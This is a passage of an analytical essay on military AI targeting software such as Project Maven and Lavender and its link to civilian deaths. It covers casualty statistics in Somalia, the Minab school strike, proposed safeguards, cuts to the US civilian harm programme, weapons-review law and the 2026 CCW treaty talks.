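Deaths per strike are the second row divided by the first. At the old rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, 35 more than before. So about 35 of the 54 additional deaths correspond to the increase in strikes, and the other 19 correspond to the increase in deaths per strike.

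The last row suggests that that toll rose because a larger share of strikes harmed civilians. The share went from one in seven, or about nine of the first 64 strikes, to one in five, or about 31 of the later 153. The harmful strikes were no deadlier than before, since dividing the deaths by those numbers gives about 2.7 per harmful strike in the earlier period and at most 2.6 in the later one.

That increase in the share could be chance. Nine of 64 strikes were harmful in the earlier period and 31 of 153 in the later one, and a gap at least this large would occur about one time in four even if the underlying risk had stayed the same. The comparison is also sensitive to missing records. If Airwars had missed eight deaths in the earlier period, the two rates would be equal. The rise in the number of strikes is far too large to be chance.

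Airwars' own figures can also support the opposite conclusion. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* gives its counts by presidency, with at least 59 civilian deaths in 67 actions under George W. Bush and Barack Obama, and at least 134 in 276 under Donald Trump. On those figures, deaths per action fell from 0.88 to 0.49. These counts include ground raids and divide the years differently, so they don't refute Shabibi's comparison, but they show how much the result depends on the choice of what to count.

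### How much of the rise was Maven?

Shabibi doesn't claim that Maven caused the deaths, and names other changes that could have caused them. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Before that, commanders needed near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration relaxed those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also began to use private contractors more.

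The timing suggests that the rules mattered more than the software. Amnesty International counted 34 American strikes in 2017 after the declaration, more than in the previous five years combined, and 47 in 2018. The pace was just under four a month both before and after Maven arrived. It rose in 2019, when the United States carried out 63 strikes, so Maven may have contributed later.

The following years fit the same explanation. The United States made only 51 strikes in Somalia during Joe Biden's four years as president, according to figures from the journalist Dave DeCamp that Common Dreams reproduces. After Trump returned to office and lifted restrictions again, the number reached a record 124 in 2025 alone, DeCamp reports in *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026). The withdrawal of most American troops in early 2021 probably reduced strikes too. But the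 software didn't get worse at finding targets under Biden, so technology doesn't easily explain why strikes fell sharply under one president and rose even more under the next.

None of this supports the claim that Maven protected civilians. If Maven had lowered deaths per strike by about a third, as the software in the invented example did, the rate would have fallen to about 0.27, and 153 strikes would have killed about 41 people. Airwars recorded at least 79 deaths. To hide a gain of that size, the looser rules would have had to almost double the risk of each strike, which is possible but which nobody has shown. Palantir told Shabibi that Maven's technology was "critical" to protecting civilians, but its reply, as quoted in Bot Mutiny, gives no figures.

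The models' accuracy is also a reason for doubt. According to Manson, Maven's first models detected objects with less than 30% accuracy, and sometimes less than 10%, on new terrain in uncertain conditions. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, where the developers had collected much of their training footage. But Manson writes that the developers saw Somalia as a place where "the operational risks of messing up weren't as high", so the trial there was not especially careful.

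### Why the effect is hard to isolate

Researchers outside the military don't know which strikes involved AI. The number of strikes that Maven aided in Iraq and Syria is classified, and in Somalia, Shabibi could compare only the periods before and after Maven's arrival. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* says the extent of human oversight of AI functions in Iran is also unclear. Without this information, researchers can't distinguish a strike on a target that a program nominated from one where an analyst found the target and a program drew the map.

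Researchers may soon have no strikes made without Maven to compare with Maven-supported strikes in the same campaign. More than 100,000 personnel now use the system, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). If almost every strike in a campaign has Maven's support, researchers have to compare that campaign with an older one, fought against a different enemy and under different rules.

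Counts of civilian deaths also differ widely. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reported that the US Africa Command had admitted killing two civilians in Somalia in over a decade, while Airwars estimated between 71 and 139. The Nation reported that Amnesty found credible evidence of 14 civilian deaths in only five strikes. Airwars later raised its estimate to between 92 and 167 deaths since 2007. The minimum for the four years in Shabibi's comparison is higher, at 104, even though the period is shorter, presumably because the two totals include allegations of different strength.

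Undercounting matters mainly because the share of deaths that observers miss changes from year to year. If they record 40 of 100 deaths in one period and 60 of 100 in the next, the toll appears to have risen by half when it hasn't changed. More strikes may attract more reporters, while a military that publishes less makes deaths harder to trace. Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to DeCamp's *US Announces Two More Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026). It has acknowledged 106 strikes in Somalia so far in 2026, and nobody can check their results against an official account.

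Official figures can also arrive late. In August 2026 the Pentagon accepted in a report that two American attacks in Yemen the year before had killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). If a study of those strikes a few months earlier had counted only the deaths the military had admitted, it would have missed these deaths.

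Even when a death is well documented, it may be unclear who caused it. In November 2025 people in and around the Somali town of Jamaame reported that at least 21 civilians had died. Airwars found that some sources blamed American air strikes while others blamed ground operations by American-trained Somali troops or clan militias. *Somali Civilian Deaths Intensify Scrutiny of US Operations* (2026) summarises a Guardian investigation that attributed at least 12 deaths to an American drone strike. The US military acknowledges strikes in the area but no civilian deaths. Attribution was just as hard in the years before Maven. Horn Diplomat reported that the UN counted 74 air strikes in Somalia between January 2016 and October 2017 and listed only 14 as "US supported". Attributing a few strikes or deaths to a different air force would considerably change the earlier rate in Shabibi's comparison.

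### Data that would settle the question

Militaries already hold much of the necessary information. For each strike, researchers would need to know whether the software nominated the target, checked it, estimated the harm, planned the attack or only displayed it. They would also need the type of target, the rules in force, the casualty forecast and the time staff spent on the review. Records of the nominations that people rejected and the attacks they cancelled are needed too, because a strike that a program helped prevent leaves no physical evidence to investigate.

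Investigators would then have to establish what happened on the ground, using the same method for every strike and preferably without knowing whether software had been involved. CNA's Larry Lewis told O'Connor that the biggest risk was "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", rather than whether a person or a machine decided.

A fair comparison is harder to arrange, because no army will choose at random which houses to bomb. An army could, however, introduce a new program at its headquarters in random order, so that for a few months some would have it and others wouldn't, while all followed the same rules. Researchers could also run a program on old files whose outcomes are known and compare its recommendations with the staff's decisions. That would be safer and quicker, but it wouldn't show how people behave when they rely on the program.

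Detecting whether a program reduces civilian harm also requires many strikes. If one strike in five harms civilians and the program lowers that share by a third, a standard calculation shows that investigators would need to examine about 490 strikes with the program and 490 without it, nearly 1,000 in all, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The United States has acknowledged about 230 strikes in Somalia since the start of 2025, so even perfect records from there would be too few. The Iran campaign had enough strikes, but almost all of them used Maven, which leaves few for comparison.

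Researchers would have to compare the totals for each headquarters as well as the results of individual strikes. If they only matched each strike that used software with a similar one that didn't, they might find fewer deaths per strike but miss that the headquarters with the software had carried out twice as many strikes.

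## Safeguards and the legal duties behind them

Armies can fix a system that has visibly failed without waiting for such studies. After the Minab strike, the US military and Palantir made dozens of changes to the Maven Smart System, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting.

### What changed in Maven

Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source intelligence about civilian activity near targets and tightened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

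These changes fit the reported causes of the Minab error well. The school had a website and appeared in business listings, so a program comparing public information with the official label could have flagged the contradiction.

Maven can't correct the official intelligence databases. If an analyst using Maven learns that a "naval building" is a school, the old label stays in the database until someone who maintains it makes the change, and a planner who uses the database directly will still see a naval building. The 2019 correction failed in much the same way, because the analyst recorded it in one tool and the planners relied on another. The restriction is sensible, because a program that could change the database could also mislabel a clinic as a barracks. A safer design would send each proposed correction to the Defense Intelligence Agency and suspend the target until an analyst there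 had accepted or rejected it. Nothing published suggests that Maven does this.

Pentagon officials also stress that Maven doesn't select or remove targets by itself. A flag therefore only informs people, and commanders who bypassed warnings before the war could bypass a flag too. The Pentagon hasn't published how many wrong targets the new checks have caught or how many flags staff have dismissed. Some defense officials still fear another strike based on outdated intelligence.

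### Software that rules targets out

Most targeting software searches for signs that something is a target. A second program can search for evidence against this, such as a school's website or a red crescent on a roof, to help catch wrong labels produced by people or computers.

Suppose that software nominates 1,000 targets, 100 of them wrong, and that a checking program flags 60% of the wrong ones and 5% of the right ones. Staff then have to re-examine 105 files, 60 wrong and 45 right. At half an hour each, this takes about 53 hours, or a little over five hours if ten teams split the work. If they resolve every flag correctly, the list keeps all 900 lawful targets but still contains 40 wrong ones.

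The check becomes harder to keep up as the nominations become more accurate. If only 10 of the 1,000 are wrong, the program flags 6 of those and about 50 correct ones, so roughly nine flags in ten are false alarms. Someone who has just dismissed 20 false alarms may not look closely at the next flag.

The checking program also needs different data from the program that nominated the target, or it will repeat the same mistakes. Open-source information helps, but a village clinic may have no web page, and an enemy can register an ammunition dump as a kindergarten. When the checking program flags a target, a person therefore still has to look again and decide what the building is.

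There is little direct evidence of how well such tools work. The Pentagon's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026) describes an AI assistant that helps staff analyse data about civilians, and a layer of such data that the centre built for Maven. In an army exercise called Scarlet Dragon, the assistant cut the time that civil affairs staff needed to validate information about civilians by 97%. The report gives no figure for accuracy and describes the benefit as freeing staff for other tasks. Civilians would benefit more if commanders used some of the saved time for further checks.

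### Expiry dates and warnings that block a strike

An expiry date takes a target off the list if nobody has confirmed it within a set period. This guards against labels that were correct when assigned but are now out of date. Suppose 1% of military buildings pass into civilian use each year. Out of 1,000 buildings that analysts last confirmed as military seven years ago, about 68 would now be civilian. If they had confirmed them 90 days ago, only two or three would be.

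The routine checks would need few analysts. A list of 13,000 fixed sites, as many as the targets that American forces struck in the first 38 days of the Iran war, would need about 144 checks a day to keep every entry under 90 days old. That would take three analysts working eight-hour shifts if each check took ten minutes, or twelve if each took forty. The military disadvantage is that a genuine target lapses when cloud or a shortage of satellites prevents a check.

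American forces already had a 90-day limit on the images they used for collateral damage estimates, so a time limit would not be new. But a limit achieves little if staff can renew an entry without looking at the site. Staff reportedly reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its label. Renewal should require a new image or source.

Sometimes people know about a problem and go ahead anyway, as CNN's sources said happened before the Iran war. A blocking warning addresses this by stopping the program from passing on a target's coordinates until a named person has updated the entry or written down a reason for proceeding. Updating the entry takes minutes if a recent image is available. That may be too long when an enemy launcher is about to fire, so crews need an override that records who used it and alerts a superior.

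If a force blocks strikes over every minor gap in the data, its staff will soon record checks they haven't made. Blocks are better reserved for a few serious conditions, such as an expired entry or a protected building inside the hazard radius. They can't stop a commander who is determined to strike, but they would leave a record that he knew about the problem. Investigators of the Minab strike have had to piece together such evidence from unnamed officials.

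### Reviewers, limits, logs and inquiries

A reviewer with a recent image or a second source can catch bad information that they would miss by reading only the program's file. Providing this evidence mostly takes extra staff, since somebody has to find and read it. The experiments on human review support the practice only indirectly, by showing that people readily change their minds when they have little evidence of their own.

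Limits on the number of targets per reviewer address hurried approval. Defense One (2026) argued after Minab that Maven moves targets through the process faster than people can validate them. A limit directly reduces the number of strikes, and commanders will want to lift it when the enemy attacks. The total number of targets allowed also has to fall when reviewers leave. If each specialist in civilian harm can examine eight targets a day, the daily total falls from 128 to eight when a staff of sixteen is cut to one. Without this rule, a headquarters can cut its reviewers and keep the same number of strikes.

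Logs help investigators find the cause of an error, though they don't prevent the first one. A useful log would record the age of the data, the program's score, every warning on the screen and who dismissed it, and how long the review took. For Minab, such a log could show whether the warnings reached the reviewers or disappeared when another program copied the record. Recorded data let the *Vincennes* inquiry establish that the crew's reports of a descent were wrong.

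Keeping a log takes almost no time during an attack. The main drawbacks are lost secrecy and embarrassment, because a record of three-second approvals could help an enemy's propaganda or a prosecutor. Independent researchers could work with much less than a full log, and it would help them just to know whether each strike used AI. Bot Mutiny quotes a report in The Intercept that the Pentagon discloses this so rarely that establishing AI's role in civilian harm is "nigh impossible".

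An inquiry after harm should stop the same error from happening again. Civilian harm in Afghanistan dropped once commanders understood its causes, which is the best evidence that this can work. The Patriot shootdowns show what can happen when lessons from testing don't reach the crews.

Brian Hudson points out in Foreign Policy In Focus that no American rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. A complete pause during a war could leave enemy launchers free to fire. A narrower rule would suspend attacks only on targets that share the suspected fault. After Minab, it would have suspended attacks on fixed sites with outdated entries but allowed attacks on launchers that analysts had just located.

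### The American civilian harm programme

The United States had begun to build several of these safeguards. In 2022, after the Kabul drone strike, then defense secretary Lloyd Austin adopted the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan*. It created a centre for analysis and training, and put teams in the regional commands to help commanders understand how civilians lived and moved in a war zone. According to ProPublica, the plan called for mapping civilians' presence in real time before an attack. After reported harm, staff were to find out what went wrong and include the lessons in training.

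Some of the staff acted as a "red team" that challenged proposed strikes. The Department of War reports that Central Command put red-team analysts and specialists on the civilian environment directly into the targeting process for Operation Poseidon Archer, an American campaign against the Houthis in Yemen. This arrangement is close to the independent review described above.

The programme shrank quickly after Pete Hegseth became defense secretary in 2025. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), a ProPublica investigation, gives most of the staffing figures.

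| | Staff before the cuts | Staff after the cuts | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole programme | just under 200 | about two dozen, some part-time | about 88% |
| Civilian Protection Center of Excellence | about 40 | 9 | 78% |
| Central Command's team | 16 | 1 | 94% |

Former personnel told ProPublica that about 90% of the programme was gone, which is consistent with the first row of the table. The Department of War describes the cut at the centre as "approximately two thirds", but by its own figures the cut was more than three-quarters. An earlier ProPublica report put Central Command's original team at 10 and said the military had refilled "a handful" of posts for the Iran campaign, so the command may have had slightly more help than the table shows.

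Hegseth had asked the top commanders to choose between a 65% cut to the programme, a small office in Washington and abolition. Nine chose the 65% cut, and two rejected all three options because they wanted to keep the whole programme. Central Command warned in a memo that cutting its team would bring an "increased risk of target misidentification". But the army's acting secretary called the programme redundant and recommended that Congress repeal the law behind it.

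The Pentagon says it is reassessing the work and has moved its functions into the combatant commands, according to *Pentagon concedes it’s reworking how it wants to handle efforts*. It did not respond to ProPublica's questions about the commanders' poll or the programme's possible revival. When the army absorbed the centre into other offices in June 2025, one official called it streamlining and another "strategic sidelining", as *Army Eliminates Office for Minimizing Civilian Deaths on Battlefields* (2025) reported. Moving specialists into the commands could be sensible, because officers choose targets there, but the commands lost specialists too. Central Command said it needed at least nine to function.

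Critics of the programme argue that the laws of war and existing procedures already protect civilians, and that extra oversight could make commanders hesitate. Hesitation can do harm, but most of the commanders who would have suffered from it wanted to keep the programme's staff. Their view on this point counts for more than the advocacy groups' or the army secretary's.

In May 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general found that officials had effectively been shutting down parts of the plan, possibly in breach of federal law, after progress that had lasted until 2025 (Stars and Stripes, 2026). In April, Hegseth's policy chief, Elbridge Colby, had proposed restarting the programme with 70 full-time staff, 35% of the original number. His memo said they would handle investigations, reports to Congress and payments to victims. All of that work happens after a strike, though the proposal would also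 let the regional commands rebuild their teams.

Former staff say the programme could have made a difference in Iran, because they would have spent months before the war mapping civilian life and updating the no-strike list. That is plausible for Minab, where a glance at a recent image might have been enough, and Bloomberg's sources listed staff cuts among the causes. But it isn't certain, since even a full team of 16 would have faced about 1,000 targets on the first day. The programme cost around $80 million a year, so the government didn't need to cut it to pay for the war.

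The cuts also ended work on a data platform that would have given the military a standard way to store information about civilian harm. Staff began looking for an existing system to use instead. Without a standard system, the lessons of an inquiry can end up in a separate tool, as the 2019 note about the school did.

### Reviewing a weapon, and software that may not be one

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state doesn't have to publish the result. The United States is not a party to the Protocol but reviews new weapons under its own policy.

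A drone that selects and attacks targets clearly needs a legal review. Whether software like Lavender or Maven needs one depends on how widely one reads "means or method". On a narrow reading, such software is like a map or binoculars, because it informs the people who decide how to use weapons. On a wider reading, a program that selects which names or buildings an officer sees is part of the force's method of attack. The wider reading makes more sense for programs that nominate targets, because Lavender's rate of false positives could determine who died.

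Even a careful review can miss later changes. Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video, so reviewers at that stage would have had no reason to test its target nominations. Lavender's users reportedly changed its error rate by lowering the cut-off, without altering the program. To be useful, a review would have to set conditions, such as the permitted cut-offs and kinds of target, and the army would have to repeat the review whenever anyone changed them.

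The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, sets American policy on autonomy in weapons. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't ban autonomous weapons, but it requires realistic testing, and most weapons that select and engage targets by themselves need senior officials' approval before development and again before use. Supervised systems that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks are exempt from that senior review, an exception that suits weapons such as Patriot.

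The directive regulates weapons, so it largely does not cover a program that only gives a person a list of buildings. At Minab, people entered coordinates and a Tomahawk flew to them. Full compliance with the directive would not have corrected the label on the school.

### When precaution requires software, and when it rules software out

CNA's researchers suggested that a more accurate autonomous weapon might become a "feasible precaution" that commanders would have to use. The same reasoning applies more easily to a program that checks targets. If a headquarters already owns a program that reliably recognises schools and takes two minutes to run, a commander who bombs a school without running it will struggle to show that he did everything feasible to verify the target.

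The program has to be available and known to work in that kind of place, and there must be time to use it. Article 57 isn't usually read as requiring a state to buy the best equipment, and states that own only unguided bombs may still fight. A well-equipped army may therefore have to do more than a poor one. This could tempt a government not to buy tools that would add to its obligations, though the duty of constant care makes deliberate ignorance hard to defend.

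The law requires attackers to verify their targets, but not to find more of them. The duty of precaution can therefore oblige a commander to use software that checks targets and warns of problems. Software that only adds targets to the list would need some other justification.

Several rules limit what a commander can do with untested software, although no article mentions it. A classification with an unknown error rate can't by itself remove doubt about whether a person is a civilian. Relying on a very unreliable program may also make attacks indiscriminate, as Wolf argues.

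Testing also needs enough cases. If a program makes no mistakes on 50 representative files, its true error rate could still be nearly 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 files without a mistake, the upper limit is about 1%. These figures hold only if the test files resemble those the program will handle in war, and radar software that failed on new terrain shows how easily the two may differ.

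Armies have always used sources whose reliability they couldn't measure, including paid informants, so a complete ban on untested software would be stricter than the rule for human sources. A sensible commander treats an informant's tip as a reason to investigate, and can treat an untested program's output the same way, provided that somebody confirms each nomination with independent evidence. That is manageable for ten names but not for 37,000, so whether the use is lawful depends partly on how many names the program produces.

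### The treaty talks in Geneva

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon. In August 2026, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, jointly called for prohibitions and restrictions on these weapons. The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026) quotes their warning about "a moral red line: the autonomous targeting of humans by machines". They first appealed in 2023, asking states to act by 2026.

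In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC welcomed a set of draft elements and said they reflected areas where states' views had converged. The remaining dispute was over whether to turn them into binding law.

At the treaty's Seventh Review Conference, which ended on 21 November 2026, the 128 member states did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes this to opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, which could block the decision because it required consensus. Instead, a group of government experts will draft an international instrument in 2027 and 2028, and only then will states decide whether it should be binding.

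The United States prefers voluntary norms. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already governs autonomous weapons, and raised procedural objections. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states on that side in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, although JURIST describes them more cautiously as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

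Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the compromise a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. Both reactions are understandable, because the experts now have a mandate to draft an instrument instead of just discussing one, but any state can still block its adoption. Armies will also have had two more years to deploy the weapons.

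Supporters could negotiate elsewhere, as states did for the treaties banning anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. That would avoid the veto, and a strong treaty might influence armies that stayed outside it. But the United States and Russia have joined neither treaty, and they would probably reject this one too. A weaker text that they accepted might protect more people than a strict one that bound only states without such weapons, though a weak text could make current practice look acceptable.

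### Why a treaty on autonomous weapons could miss decision support

The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) defines autonomous weapons as those that select and apply force to targets "without human intervention", and says their users probably won't know who or what will be struck, or when and where. The user of a decision-support system normally knows this. An officer approving a strike sees a name or an address on the screen, but the danger is that the label beside it is wrong.

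A treaty built on this definition would not cover the American process that led to Minab or the Israeli one in which a reviewer reportedly spent 20 seconds on a junior militant's file, because a person approved the attack in both. Such a treaty could also give armies a reason to keep a token human approval, since one click might be enough to exempt a system.

Negotiators could close part of this gap by requiring human intervention to be meaningful. The ICRC already uses the phrase "meaningful human control", and a treaty could specify that a 20-second approval without access to the evidence does not qualify. Inspectors would struggle to verify compliance, but logs of review times and dismissed warnings would help.

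Extending the treaty to all targeting software would also make agreement less likely. Almost every modern strike uses a database or a digital map, so a broad definition would cover far more of the equipment states already have. Countries that want a ban on weapons that seek out and attack people may reasonably prefer to finish that treaty first and deal with decision-support software separately.

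In June 2026 UN member states held separate, informal exchanges on AI in the military domain, a subject wide enough to include software that recommends targets. These were not treaty negotiations. For decision support, Russia's argument that existing law applies is fairly strong, because Article 57 already covers the Minab strike. But the article doesn't specify how old an image may be, what evidence a reviewer must see or what records an army must keep. States could agree on these details in a voluntary code, and an army could put them in its own rules without waiting for other states.
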